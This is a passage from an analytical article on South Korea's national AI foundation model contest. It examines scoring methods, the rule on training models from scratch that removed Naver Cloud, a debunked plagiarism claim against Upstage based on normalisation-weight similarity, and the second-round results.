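More likely, the organisers scaled the January marks so that the best team got 25. In August, the ministry stressed that users had marked each model on an absolute scale rather than comparing the teams. That emphasis would make sense if the ministry had changed the method, but it did not say how the January scores had worked.

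A fixed number of points for each place would also have given the winner full marks. But the organisers can't simply have awarded whole numbers of points by place, because the five teams averaged 20.76 points, a total of about 103.8.

If the user scores were scaled, LG's full marks would mean that users liked its model best of the five, not that they found nothing wrong with it. Suppose, for illustration, that LG's average mark was 3.8 out of 5, close to the best mark in August. Without scaling, LG would have received 19 points instead of 25, and the other four teams would have averaged about 15 instead of 19.7. LG's lead in the user trials would shrink from 5.3 points to 4. LG would still come first, but with a total of 84.2 instead of 90.2.

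### How size affects running cost

The cost of running a model depends on its active parameters, which determine the computation needed (about two operations per parameter for each token), and its total parameters, which determine the memory needed.

A.X K1 and the larger of Naver Cloud's two models make a useful comparison because they have almost the same number of active parameters.

| | SK Telecom, A.X K1 | Naver Cloud, HyperCLOVA X 32B Think |
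|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 33 billion | 32 billion |
| Total parameters | 519 billion | 32 billion |
| Operations per token | About 66 billion | About 64 billion |
| Memory for the weights, at one byte each | 519 gigabytes | 32 gigabytes |
| 80-gigabyte chips needed to hold them | 7 | 1 |

Whether A.X K1 is expensive to run depends heavily on who runs it. A small company that installed it for a few employees would have to pay for seven chips that would sit idle most of the time, compared with one chip for Naver's model. A service with millions of users would need many chips to handle the computation for either model, so their costs per answer would be much closer.

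The cost of an answer also depends on how much the model writes. If two models cost the same per token but one writes twice as much reasoning before it answers, each of its answers costs about twice as much.

Upstage's Solar Open needs only about half as much computation per token as LG's K-EXAONE and less than half as much memory. NC AI's VAETKI has a similar advantage. Bizhankook suggested that Upstage's smaller model suited an evaluation that rewarded low cost. But the users preferred K-EXAONE to both models, so either running cost mattered little to them or they thought K-EXAONE's quality justified its higher cost.

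The users also probably could not have judged the cost from a website. A visitor notices the speed, but a team can make its site faster by using more chips, which raises the cost. Prices would not have helped much either, because LG was offering free access to K-EXAONE until 28 January, according to Digital Today. The organisers may have given the users the models' sizes or some cost figures, but they have not said so.

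Lee Seung-hyun, an adjunct professor at Gachon University, later proposed that the ministry measure response times and serving costs directly in the third round, so that usability would be judged on reproducible numbers instead of impressions (서, 2026, *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*). This is a better approach, especially for running cost, which is the easiest part of the user trials to measure directly. There was little reason to leave it to opinion.

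### How far to trust the marks

The number of markers is a smaller problem than it may seem. If users' marks for a model typically differed from their average by one point on a five-point scale, the average of 49 marks would have a standard error of 1/√49, or about 0.14, which is equivalent to 0.7 points out of 25. Chance could then easily produce a gap of one or two points between two teams, but it would be very unlikely to produce LG's 5.3-point lead over the average of the others.

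Ten experts give a less precise result. If their marks for a team typically varied by three points out of 35, the standard error would be about 0.9, and a two-point gap between two teams would be weak evidence of a real difference. These spreads are assumptions, since the ministry did not publish how much the markers disagreed.

A single harsh expert could also have noticeably lowered a team's score. If nine experts gave a team 30 points and the tenth gave it 15, the plain average would be 28.5. In August, the organisers dropped the highest and lowest marks before averaging, which would have given this team 30. It is unclear whether they did so in January.

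More markers would not have fixed a bias that most of them shared, and such a bias could have had several sources. The experts couldn't mark blind because the reports they read had the companies' names on them. The users could have marked blind, but the ministry has not said whether the websites hid the models' names. Hiding them would have taken some care, since many models output their developer's name when prompted. The head of an AI start-up in Seoul would also know that LG is a large, well-resourced company and that NC AI comes from the games industry.

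The timing made this worse because LG announced on 11 January, during the evaluation period, that it had the best average on the common benchmarks. Any marker who had not finished by then could have read that LG was winning. The experts were also working during a public row over which models were truly Korean. When people complained that the government had stood by during that dispute, science minister Bae Kyung-hoon replied that the expert evaluation was under way, Digital Today reported.

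Ties between evaluators and companies are hard to avoid in a small field. The five consortia included many universities and start-ups, and the head of an AI start-up may be a supplier, customer or competitor of one of the contestants. Three first-round evaluators later sat on the panel that chose the replacement team, which also suggests that few people are qualified. Kim reported that the ministry checked the users for conflicts of interest in August, but no similar check is known for January.

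*LG Corp. Ranks First in Expert Evaluations by Dokpamo* (Kim, 2026) quotes an expert who suspected that conflict-of-interest rules might have kept the people who best understood model development off the August panel. This trade-off between strict rules and expertise is a reason to publish the rules, even if the markers stay anonymous.

The ministry had a particular reason to explain how it chose the panel, because its minister, Bae, had led LG AI Research before joining the government in 2025. There is no evidence that Bae influenced any marks, but LG's perfect score from an unnamed panel would be easier to accept if the ministry had given that explanation.

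### The case for using people

Benchmarks leave out much of what makes a model useful. Most of the tests in the teams' reports have a definite right answer that a program can check. Somebody choosing a model for a product also wants to know whether it copes with a vague request, writes natural Korean and admits when it lacks information. Choi Byung-ho, a professor at Korea University, argued that a gap between benchmarks and real usability is unavoidable, according to 서 (2026), in *과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야*. An industry insider made a similar point about the project in The Asia Business Daily's *Can the Four Dokpamo Challengers Overcome Originality Controversy and Surge Ahead?*

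Few people seem to have objected to the human marking in January. The feedback after the first round, as Money Today described it, called for stronger checks on independence and usability, which would mean more human judgement. The main objections came in August, when the team with the best benchmark score was eliminated, but some of them apply equally to the first round.

The best of these objections is that a user trial tests more than the model. Kim pointed out that usability also depends on the software and tools around a model, so a weaker model on a well-made website can beat a stronger one on a poor website. The ministry replied that the August users had judged the content of the answers, not the design of the sites. But the surrounding software can also improve the content, for instance by searching the web before the model answers, so asking users to ignore the design doesn't remove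 the software's effect.

Kim also quoted an expert who said that if usability were the aim, Korea might as well use an existing open-weight model. This goes too far, because the project already required teams to train their own models, and it is reasonable to ask whether anyone would want to use them.

The case for the expert panel is stronger than the case for the user trials, because no benchmark can establish who trained a model. The user trials needed a better design more than a smaller share of the score. All five teams had released their weights, so the organisers could have offered every model through the same plain website, removed the names and shuffled the order for each user. At one byte per weight, all five models would have fit on about 15 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and the state was already renting hundreds of chips for each of three teams.

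## The independence test that removed Naver Cloud

Naver Cloud finished in the top four on points, but the ministry removed it because its model contained weights that other companies had trained. The experts considered independence when they scored each team's technology, rather than scoring it separately, and the ministry then also made it a condition for staying in the contest.

### The rule and its three readings

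In the project notice, quoted by Digital Today, the ministry defined an independent foundation model as a Korean model whose makers do everything "from model design to pre-training", rather than a derivative made by fine-tuning a foreign model. The ministry also required that the model have no licensing problems with other companies' models, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Naver Also Faces Controversy Over 'Independent AI Project' Eligibility*.

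On 15 January, the ministry said that it had applied this rule from three perspectives: technical, policy and ethical.

The technical reading was that a team should itself design the architecture, gather the data and train the model from beginning to end. It could use open-source components, but it had to start from newly initialised weights and train them itself. The ministry called this the minimum condition.

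In policy terms, independence meant that Korea could control the model without foreign interference. A team could meet this requirement by using purely Korean technology or open-source software whose licence imposed no restrictions.

The ethical reading was about honesty: a team had to credit the work it built on and obey the licences.

A model can meet one requirement for independence and fail another. A fine-tuned copy of a freely licensed Chinese model, properly credited, would meet the ethical requirement and most of the policy one, but clearly fail the technical one. A model trained from scratch but released with uncredited third-party code would fail only the ethical one. The notice, as the press quoted it, did not specify what would happen in such cases. In January, failing the technical requirement meant elimination, while ethical faults brought criticism and perhaps a lower mark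 from the experts.

### What an encoder does

A language model works on vectors, which are lists of numbers, with one vector for each token of text. Pictures and sounds have to be turned into vectors before the model can use them, and this is the encoder's job. According to *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think*, Naver's larger model handles a picture roughly like this:

1. The software divides the picture into squares of 14 by 14 pixels. A picture of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels gives about 10,600 of them.
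2. The encoder, a neural network with its own trained weights, compares each square with its surroundings and condenses the whole picture into at most about 3,000 vectors.
3. A small adapter converts these vectors to the length that the language model expects.
4. The language model processes them together with the words of the user's question.

An audio encoder does the same for sound. The one in Naver's smaller model, Omni, produces 25 vectors for each second of speech.

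A developer can use a borrowed encoder in three ways. The developer can freeze the encoder's weights and train only the rest of the model, which saves computation and preserves what the encoder has learned. The developer can also fine-tune the encoder by training the borrowed weights further, or keep only its architecture, reset the weights to random values and train it from scratch. Only the last option meets the ministry's minimum condition.

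### What Naver Cloud had borrowed

The public dispute was about the larger model, 32B Think. By 6 January, people in the industry were claiming that its vision encoder's weights closely matched those of Alibaba's Qwen. Naver Cloud acknowledged using an external encoder. Some press reports call the source "Qwen 2.4", but Naver's technical report refers to Qwen2.5-VL, Alibaba's model for images and text.

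However, Digital Today reported that Naver Cloud considered Omni its main model for the project. Omni had more borrowed parts, which *HyperCLOVA X 8B Omni* describes in detail.

| Part of Omni | What it does | Origin | What Naver did with the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | Processes text, pictures and sound together | Naver | Trained them from scratch |
| Vision encoder | Turns pictures and video into vectors | Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL | Trained them further |
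| Audio encoder | Turns sound into vectors | Alibaba's Qwen2-Audio, which started from OpenAI's Whisper | Kept them frozen |
| Image tokeniser | Turns pictures into tokens that the model can also generate | TA-Tok, based on Google's SigLIP 2 | Kept them frozen |
| Audio tokeniser | Turns speech into a sequence of 6,561 possible sound units | A published tokeniser based on the speech recogniser SenseVoice | Reused them |
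| Image decoder | Turns generated tokens into a picture | Naver, using an existing image compressor, FLUX.1 VAE | Trained a new decoder |

The ministry's account of the problem does not quite match Naver's technical reports. At the briefing, the ministry said that Naver's report explicitly described using an open model's weights unchanged for the video and audio encoders. According to Inven Global, the ministry added that external encoders were common in development and that the problem was the "frozen state" of the weights. The weights of Omni's audio encoder were frozen, but both of Naver's reports say that the vision encoder "remains unfrozen throughout training".

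Even that phrase is slightly too strong for Omni. Naver first froze the vision encoder while it trained the adapter, mostly on captioned pictures. It then trained all the weights, including the encoder's, on 1.5 trillion tokens to make the model better at recognising Korean landmarks and reading Korean text in pictures. Even with this much extra training, the encoder still began with Alibaba's weights.

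The ministry's written explanation required the team to start from newly initialised weights, so the vision encoder failed however much Naver trained it afterwards. If the ministry had objected only to frozen weights, the encoder should have passed. Digital Today's *Government to add one elite team in homegrown foundation model project* reported that the ministry had faulted the 32B model for fine-tuning some of Qwen's weights, which also fits the stricter test. The ministry may have mixed up the two models when it spoke of frozen video and audio encoders. Either model would have failed the stricter test, so any mix-up probably didn't change the outcome, but Naver could expect a more exact reason for losing its place in the project.

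### The case for removing Naver and the case against

The ministry's main argument was that a team using another company's finished weights had not learned from experience how to train its own. Vice Minister Ryu said in The Korea Times that the team should have made demonstrable efforts to "completely reset the weights" and rebuild them with its own data.

Naver Cloud replied that it had built the core of its model from scratch with its own technology. It compared the language model to a brain and the vision encoder to an optic nerve, which only carries signals. The company said it had its own vision technology, VUClip, but had chosen a proven, standard encoder to make the whole system more stable and compatible with other technology. On 7 January, a representative told The Asia Business Daily that Naver could switch to its own encoder later (*Controversy Over 'From Scratch' Standards for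 Proprietary AI Models*).

The optic nerve comparison understates what an encoder does. The encoder has learned to pick out shapes, objects and letters, and the language model can use only the visual information the encoder passes on. Naver's own marketing also fits poorly with the idea that the encoder is a replaceable accessory. NAVER's *HyperCLOVA X OMNI* (2026), published the day before the results, presented Omni as an integrated model that learned text, images and sound together, rather than separate models connected together.

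But Naver was right that the encoder contributed little to the model's ability in text. Without it, the 32-billion-parameter model could still answer written questions, and the other four teams had entered text-only models. Naver could probably have avoided the problem by doing the same. Choi Byung-ho of Korea University told The Asia Business Daily that the company had the technology but failed to submit a model in a form that met the requirements.

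It is also unclear how small the borrowed part was. Industry sources told the newspaper that the vision encoder made up about 12% of the 32B model's parameters. That would be 3.8 billion parameters, which seems too many. The vision encoder that Naver later built has 637 million, which would be only 2% of the 32B model and 8% of Omni. According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry heard Naver's argument about the small share and said that the experts saw the matter differently. The ministry gave no figure for how much borrowing would have been acceptable.

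Some critics objected to the rule itself. Kyung-jeon Lee, a professor at Kyung Hee University, argued in Digital Today that sovereignty depends on the right to modify and operate a model, and that a country with that right need not insist on training from scratch. This is a strong objection to the policy reading. Ryu said Naver's encoders posed no licensing problems. The Asia Business Daily raised the possibility that Alibaba could withdraw permission, but standard open-source licences such as Apache 2.0 are irrevocable for versions already released, as long as users follow the terms. Alibaba could at most put later versions under stricter terms.

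Losing access to later versions would still matter. If Naver relied on Alibaba for its encoder and Alibaba stopped publishing new ones, Naver would have to improve the old one or learn to build its own. Seong-yeop Lee, a professor at Korea University, said that the project must avoid this kind of technological dependence and that the ministry's decision was predictable. The need for experience in building such components is the ministry's best reason for the rule.

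Naver had built its own encoders by June 2026. NAVER's *Seeing and hearing the field for ourselves* (2026) describes training a vision encoder from random weights on about 30 billion image-and-text samples, and an audio encoder on about 1,000 hours of speech. The company put both into a 4-billion-parameter model that beat Omni on every benchmark it reported, though much of the improvement probably came from better training in reasoning. Naver had defended borrowing as good engineering in January, but it was now pitching the new model to the defence sector, where it said customers could trust a model "only if it was built on your own technology rather than borrowed".

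The June model supports Naver's claim that it had the necessary skill. It also helps the ministry's case, because Naver's engineers gained the experience the rule was meant to produce, though after leaving the project.

### Was the rule clear enough beforehand?

The ministry's own statements are the best evidence that the meaning of "from scratch" wasn't settled in advance. When The Asia Business Daily asked about the dispute on 7 January, a ministry official said that it had not set specific criteria for the term, that there was no global standard and that discussions were continuing. On 15 January, the ministry described training from initialised weights as a basic condition that industry and academia accepted in Korea and abroad.

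The notice is ambiguous about whether the rule covers encoders. "Everything from model design to pre-training" seems to include every part of the submitted model. But the notice contrasts this with a "derivative model" made by fine-tuning a foreign one, and Naver's language model was not derived from another model. An engineer used to attaching ready-made encoders to language models could have read the rule as a ban on presenting a retrained foreign model, such as Qwen, as Korean.

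Ryu answered that the project guidelines had included relevant wording and examples, that officials had explained the concept at information sessions, and that, as far as the ministry knew, Naver had never asked about the encoders. Naver should have asked, since it had a great deal to lose and asking would have taken little effort. The ministry could also have asked the teams, since it held several detailed discussions with them about the evaluation and knew Naver was building a model for images and sound.

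Naver sent an explanation after the controversy began, but the ministry did not take it into account. According to Inven Global's transcript, the ministry said that the evaluation had already finished by then. Digital Today and Asia Business Daily report that it was still under way, which fits the dates better, because Naver was defending itself in public by 6 January and the evaluation ran until the 15th. Ryu said that accepting the statement at that stage would have caused procedural problems. That is a fair reason for not letting a team change its submission but a weaker one for ignoring an explanation, especially as the official quoted on 7 January had said that the evaluation would take the controversy into account.

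For the next round, the ministry promised more detailed guidelines and a graded score that depended on how much of the training a team had done itself. Grading is fairer than a single pass mark for a model that is mostly a team's own work, but the ministry would need a way to measure the team's share. Measured by weights, Naver trained about 98% of the model from scratch, if Think's encoder was about the size of Naver's later one. Grading each ability separately might give Naver full marks for text and very few for vision. The choice of measure could affect other teams too, because SK Telecom told The Korea Times that it planned to add images or other kinds of input to its model in the second phase.

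### The accusation against Upstage

Naver was the second company to come under suspicion, after Upstage. On 1 January, Ko Suk-hyun, chief executive of the start-up Sionic AI, claimed that Upstage's Solar Open was derived from GLM-4.5-Air, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage Firmly Denies Chinese Model Plagiarism Allegations* quoted a post in which Ko regretted that a taxpayer-funded project had received what looked like a retrained Chinese model. The charge was much more serious than the one against Naver because it concerned the whole model.

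Sionic AI had applied to the project in 2025 and failed to win a place, as Digital Today noted in its list of companies that could now try again. That gave Sionic AI an interest in the outcome, though it doesn't make the claim false.

Upstage denied the charge and invited people from the industry to a public verification meeting in Seoul the next day. Many AI developers were unconvinced by the accuser's evidence, and Kevin Ko, a machine-learning researcher at Kakao, published a rebuttal, according to Digital Today. The Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled* reported that the dispute ended after three days when the accuser apologized. The ministry still put Upstage's model through an extra round of verification, according to KoreaTechDesk.

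### Why the similarity proved so little

Ko's evidence came from the models' normalisation weights. Before the main calculations in each layer, a language model rescales the vector for each token to a standard size and then multiplies every number in it by a learned weight. In Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air, these vectors have 4,096 numbers, so each normalisation step has 4,096 weights. Ko compared the two models' lists of weights and found a cosine similarity of 0.99.

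Cosine similarity measures whether two lists of numbers point in the same direction:

cosine similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| |**b**|).

The numerator is the sum of the products of numbers in the same position in each list, and the denominator is the product of the two lists' geometric lengths. A result of 1 means one list is a scaled copy of the other. Unrelated lists whose numbers vary around zero give a result near 0.

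However, normalisation weights do not vary around zero. Developers usually start them all at 1, and they mostly stay positive during training. Suppose that two lists of *n* numbers are completely independent but have the same mean μ and spread (standard deviation) σ. The sum of the products will be about *n*μ², and each list's squared length will be about *n*(μ² + σ²). The cosine similarity is therefore about

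μ² / (μ² + σ²).

With a mean of 1 and a spread of 0.2, this is 1/1.04, or 0.96, even if nothing was copied. A spread of 0.1 gives 0.99, the figure that started the dispute.

A pair of lists with four invented weights each shows the same thing:

- First model: 1.2, 0.8, 1.2, 0.8
- Second model: 1.2, 1.2, 0.8, 0.8

The sum of the products is 4.00 and each squared length is 4.16, so the cosine similarity is again 0.96. Subtracting the mean of 1 from every number leaves 0.2, −0.2, 0.2, −0.2 for the first model and 0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2 for the second. The products now add up to zero. The lists have the same average but unrelated patterns, so the original cosine similarity mostly reflected that average.

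Subtracting the means before computing cosine similarity gives the Pearson correlation. Sionic AI recalculated its results this way in *Solar-GLM Derivation Analysis Revisited* and added two models for comparison. INTELLECT-3 is a known fine-tuned version of GLM-4.5-Air, and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE is unrelated to the others. The figures below are for the layer with the highest cosine similarity in each pair.

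| Pair | Relationship | Cosine similarity | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar Open and GLM-4.5-Air | Alleged copy | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| INTELLECT-3 and GLM-4.5-Air | Known derivative | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and Solar Open | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |
| Phi-3.5-MoE and GLM-4.5-Air | Unrelated | 0.99 | 0.02 |

Solar Open appears no more similar to GLM than Microsoft's model does. Two independent lists of 4,096 numbers typically have a correlation of about 1/√4,096, or 0.016, by chance, so a correlation of 0.02 is what one would expect from unrelated models.

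Sionic also compared every layer of Solar Open with every layer of GLM. If Upstage had started from GLM's weights, layer 10 of one model should have resembled layer 10 of the other far more than it resembled layer 30. But the average cosine similarity was 0.95 for layers in the same position and 0.94 for layers in different positions.

This test would have detected a copy even after further training. Fine-tuning INTELLECT-3 changed more than 90% of the normalisation weights in the first three layers, but the changes were so small (about 0.0005 on average in the first layer) that the correlation stayed close to 1.

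### What would show copying

Sionic AI concluded that normalisation weights alone cannot settle whether one model derives from another. It calculated that they make up less than 0.0002% of a model of Solar Open's size. Someone hiding a copy could also shuffle the 4,096 positions consistently throughout the model, which would destroy the correlation without changing the model's output. But a shuffle alone can't explain the results for Solar Open, because it would leave the values unchanged. In the layer that Sionic plotted, Solar Open's sampled weights ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and GLM's from 0.5 to 1.0.

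Better evidence would come from the large sets of weights in the attention and expert networks, which contain most of what a model has learned. Their values are spread around zero, so two independently trained models should have a cosine similarity close to 0. A high value across many layers would be very hard to explain without a shared origin. An investigator could also give both models the same texts and compare their internal activity, using methods designed to detect copies that have been fine-tuned. With either test, the investigator should also test unrelated models and a known derivative for comparison, which would have exposed the flaw in Ko's first analysis.

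The claim about Naver's encoder was better supported from the start than the one about Upstage's model. The Asia Business Daily reported that the encoder's weights had both a high cosine similarity and a high Pearson correlation with Qwen's, and Naver then confirmed that they came from Qwen. In Upstage's case, the correlation was close to zero and the company denied any copying, so the different outcomes were justified.

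All five teams had published their weights, so the ministry could have compared each model with the leading open-weight models before the evaluation. The comparison would not have caught every trick, but it would have given officials better evidence than a social media argument. In *South Korea's AI-model plagiarism spat ends fast, leaving hard questions*, Yoo (2026) counted the handling of such scrutiny among the problems the apology left unsolved.

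### Borrowed code

Critics also said that SK Telecom's A.X K1 partly resembled a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Finejin's *Korea's indigenous AI model project faces debate over use of open-source components* reported that the claims concerned inference code linked to DeepSeek, and that Upstage's inference code had come under scrutiny too.

Inference code loads a model's weights and uses them to produce answers. Both companies said this code was separate from the model and was meant to make the model easier for others to run. SK Telecom added that the code had nothing to do with whether the company had trained its model from scratch. Its *A.X K1 Technical Report* says the company did so.

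This answer is mostly right. Similar inference code is not evidence of copied training, because anyone can rewrite the code without changing the model's weights. It can still indicate a similar architecture, because the code has to carry out the calculations that the architecture requires. A.X K1 uses multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced. But DeepSeek published the method for others to use, and nearly all language models are variations on the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017. Ryu mentioned the transformer at the briefing as an example of open technology that every company uses.

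According to Finejin, Upstage's code was under the MIT licence and SK Telecom's was under Apache 2.0. Both licences require developers to credit the original authors, and Apache 2.0 also requires them to disclose major changes.

The ministry treated the complaints against Upstage and SK Telecom as faults of attribution. It said it had checked the technical reports of the four teams other than Naver Cloud and found that all four had designed their models and trained the weights themselves. The experts had criticised how Upstage and SK Telecom cited their references, but broadly agreed that this was an ethical shortcoming and not a reason to fail them.

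The distinction makes sense, since a company can add a missing credit in minutes but has to train a new encoder to replace a borrowed one. But the ministry was much stricter about training than about design. Under the technical reading, a model needed an original architecture as well as original training, but officials have not explained how much of a published design a team could reuse. Some people in the industry wanted the ministry to state the limit explicitly, because they thought it unreasonable to treat a borrowed architecture as a breach.

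### Two teams out instead of one

With Naver Cloud and NC AI out, the ministry had three teams instead of the planned four. Both companies had ten days to object before the results became final.

The three remaining teams started the second phase immediately, because the state was already paying for their rented GPUs. The ministry opened the empty place to any capable company, including the two it had just eliminated, and promised that their first-round results would not count against them. It would give the new team the same time and computing power as the others. When journalists asked whether this second chance was meant to favour a particular company, the ministry said it was not, and that it wanted as many companies as possible to gain experience with the GPUs. If nobody suitable applied, it might divide the spare resources among the three teams.

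Naver said it accepted the decision and would not return. To reapply, it would have had to replace its encoders or enter a text-only model, which would have meant giving up the feature that set it apart. NC AI also declined to reapply, as did Kakao, which had not been selected in 2025. Digital Today reported that the industry saw KT, Konan Technology and Motif Technologies as the most likely applicants. Motif eventually took the open place.

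## How the scores compare with an outside index and the second round

K-EXAONE also did well in January on the Artificial Analysis index, which the ministry had no part in. According to The Korea Times, it scored 32, ranking first among Korean models and seventh among open-weight models worldwide. In August, its successor ranked last of four Korean models on a newer version of the index, and LG AI Research finished third in the second round of the contest.

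### What the index measures

Artificial Analysis runs the same tests on every model and combines the results into one index score. For the second round, the South Korean government asked the company to test the competing models on version 4.1.1 of the index, which has nine tests.

| Test | What it covers |
|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 | Tasks from real occupations |
| τ³-Banking | Using software tools to handle banking requests |
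| Terminal-Bench v2.1 | Coding and work on a computer's command line |
| SciCode | Programming for scientific problems |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Very hard questions from many fields |
| GPQA Diamond | Postgraduate-level science questions |
| CritPt | Reasoning in physics |
| AA-Omniscience | Factual knowledge, and whether the model makes things up |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning about long documents |

One company does all the testing for the index. This avoids the main problem with the teams' own reports, which is that each team chose its own reasoning settings and test software.

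The index is also much harder than the tests on which K-EXAONE did best. It leaves out school mathematics, MMLU-Pro and IFEval, where K-EXAONE scored between 84 and 93. LG's January report included versions of four of the index's nine tests, and K-EXAONE averaged only about 44 on them. Its index score of 32 came from an earlier version of the index with different tests, but that score is still consistent with its average of 72 on the ministry's 13 tests.

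The index score does not cover speed, price or Korean-language ability. A member of the National AI Strategy Committee told Kim that the index was useful for comparing models quickly but could not fully measure how well an AI agent handles long, multi-step tasks.

### Seventh place in January

The ten highest-scoring open-weight models in January included six from China, three from the United States and K-EXAONE. This is a good result for a team that had about five months and 512 state-funded chips.

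The ranking excluded closed models, whose developers don't release the weights. Six open-weight models ranked above K-EXAONE, and the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were almost certainly ahead of it too, so it was probably no higher than tenth overall. The rank also doesn't show how many points separated K-EXAONE from the leaders.

LG's announcement gave no index scores for the other four Korean teams. LG's score of 32 ranked first in Korea, so no other Korean model on the index had scored higher, but the runner-up could have scored 31 or 15. The index ranking therefore supports LG's first place in the ministry's contest but doesn't show whether the lead was large.

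### What Epoch AI's list certifies

LG also publicised that Epoch AI, an American non-profit research institute, had added K-EXAONE to its list of notable AI models. That gave LG five models on the list, more than any other Korean company.

Epoch AI uses the list to study trends, such as growth in the computation used for training. A model can qualify by meeting any one of several criteria, such as an improvement on the best known result on a recognised benchmark, wide use, many citations or historical importance. Inclusion means that researchers consider the model worth tracking. It does not certify the model's quality or that a company trained it from scratch.

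Inclusion on the list is a weak indicator of relative quality, as the second round illustrates. Lee (2026) reported in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut* that Epoch AI had recognised all four teams' models as notable, although their index scores ranged from 31 to 47.

Politicians like such lists because they produce simple national totals. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon, defending the South Korean government's record in September, pointed out that Stanford University's AI Index 2026 had counted eight notable Korean models for 2025, behind only the United States and China. But the models people choose to use are better evidence of competitiveness than the number on a list, and Bae acknowledged that many Korean workplaces were still using Chinese open-weight models.

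### Motif's entry and the new rules

Motif Technologies, a start-up that had failed to win a place in 2025, joined in February 2026 through an additional selection. The four teams then had until the summer to prepare new models. LG submitted K-EXAONE 2.0, SK Telecom submitted A.X K2, Upstage submitted Solar Open 2, and Motif submitted Motif 3.

For the second round, the ministry kept the 40/35/25 split but changed much of the scoring within it. It dropped the 13 common benchmarks and the target benchmark, gave the Artificial Analysis index 25 points, and raised the NIA benchmark from 10 points to 15.

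Points were proportional to the index score, so a score of 47.4 out of 100 earned 11.9 of the 25 points. Full marks on the index in August would have required a score of 100, which no model comes close to, whereas in January a team could get full marks on the target benchmark by matching a foreign model it had helped to choose.

The ministry also split the user trials between a panel of 49 AI professionals, who awarded 15 points, and a new panel of ordinary citizens, who awarded 10. About 1,400 people applied to join the public panel, according to 안. The ministry drew 200 of them at random within quotas for age and gender, and 185 took part. The rest had conflicts of interest or did not submit their marks.

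According to Kim, the ministry agreed on these rules with the teams beforehand, and nobody objected to the final version. That weakens later complaints about the weights, though a start-up that depends on the government for its chips may not feel free to object.

### The second-round scores

The ministry announced on 18 August that LG, SK Telecom and Upstage had advanced and Motif had been eliminated. It eventually published all the scores.

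| Part | Maximum | SK Telecom | Upstage | LG | Motif |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 25 | 8.8 | 9.4 | 7.8 | 11.9 |
| NIA benchmark | 15 | 13.4 | 13.3 | 12.8 | 12.7 |
| Experts | 35 | 29.3 | 29.1 | 29.5 | 27.1 |
| AI professionals | 15 | 11.6 | 10.8 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| Public panel | 10 | 7.5 | 7.3 | 7.6 | 5.7 |
| Total | 100 | 70.6 | 69.9 | 69.0 | 65.8 |

The top three were within 1.6 points of each other. SK Telecom and LG both received 48.4 out of 60 from the human markers, so SK Telecom's lead over LG came entirely from the benchmarks.

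Motif had the best benchmark total by almost two points. Its index score of 47 put it tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models. It scored 74.9 on Terminal-Bench, far more than the other three Korean teams. Motif scored 4.0 points higher than LG on the benchmarks but 2.4 lower with the experts and 4.8 lower with the users, so it finished 3.2 points behind.

Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung said that the public panel had not affected who was eliminated. The scores support this, since Motif would still have been last without the panel's 10 points. It would also have been last, by 0.3 points, if the professionals' marks alone had been left out. But without either user panel, the totals out of 75 would have been as follows.

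- Upstage: 51.8
- Motif: 51.7
- SK Telecom: 51.5
- LG: 50.1

LG would have gone out instead. The user trials as a whole therefore decided which team left, even though neither panel did so alone.

The ministry said it eliminated Motif because of usability. It praised LG's model for reliability and risk management, SK Telecom's for mathematics, Korean and large-scale commercial use, and Upstage's for its integration with the internet portal Daum and its work with the chip-maker FuriosaAI. Large companies and start-ups with a big internet partner can show this kind of use more easily than a research company like Motif can.

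### Why LG fell from first to third

LG's total dropped from 90.2 points in January to 69.0 in August.

| Part | Maximum | January | August | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 33.6 | 20.6 | −13.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 31.6 | 29.5 | −2.1 |
| Users | 25 | 25.0 | 18.9 | −6.1 |
| Total | 100 | 90.2 | 69.0 | −21.2 |

Most of this drop probably came from changes in the marking. The teams' average benchmark score also fell, from about 30.4 to 22.5, although their models had improved. The organisers probably scaled up the users' marks in January, and they did not do so in August. LG's fall in rank is therefore more informative than its fall in points.

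K-EXAONE scored 32 on the Artificial Analysis index in January, and K-EXAONE 2.0 scored 31 in August. The two scores are on different scales because Artificial Analysis changed its criteria in late June, so the lower score doesn't show a lack of progress. On LG's own set of 24 benchmarks, the new model averaged 70.1 and the old one 63.3.

Changing the tests in an index can lower a model's score considerably, even if the model stays the same. K-EXAONE scored 73.2 on τ²-Bench, the set of customer-service cases in LG's January report. On the newer τ³ banking cases, LG AI Research reports 14.2 for K-EXAONE 2.0, which is higher than the scores of two strong Chinese models, GLM-5.1 (11.5) and Qwen3.5 (13.4). In an index of nine equally weighted tests, replacing one on which a model scored 73 with one on which it scored 14 would lower its total by about 6.6 points. The right comparison would use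 the original K-EXAONE's score on version 4.1.1, but neither LG nor the ministry appears to have published it.

The change of contestants does not explain LG's fall. The two teams that overtook LG had both competed in January, and Motif, the only newcomer, finished below it. If anything, LG had fewer rivals after Naver Cloud and NC AI left.

K-EXAONE 2.0 was better than its predecessor, but SK Telecom and Upstage seem to have improved more. 안 and 서 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 2차 관문 넘은 LG·SKT·업스테이지 "실사용·기술 경쟁력 높일 것*, gave SK Telecom's reported average gains as 32.2 percentage points on 14 benchmarks and about 83.9 on tests of long documents and agents. The company probably meant per cent, at least for the second figure, because its previous model had already scored 36 on AA-LCR and 58 on the telecoms cases of τ²-Bench. Neither score could have risen by 84 points on a scale that ends at 100.

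### LG's case for putting scale first

Lim Woohyung, co-president of LG AI Research, said after the second round that making the model much larger had been unavoidable because small models could not close the gap with the global technology companies. Lim conceded that the improvement since the first round might look modest, but the company regarded this as a necessary technical stage toward a model that could compete with the best.

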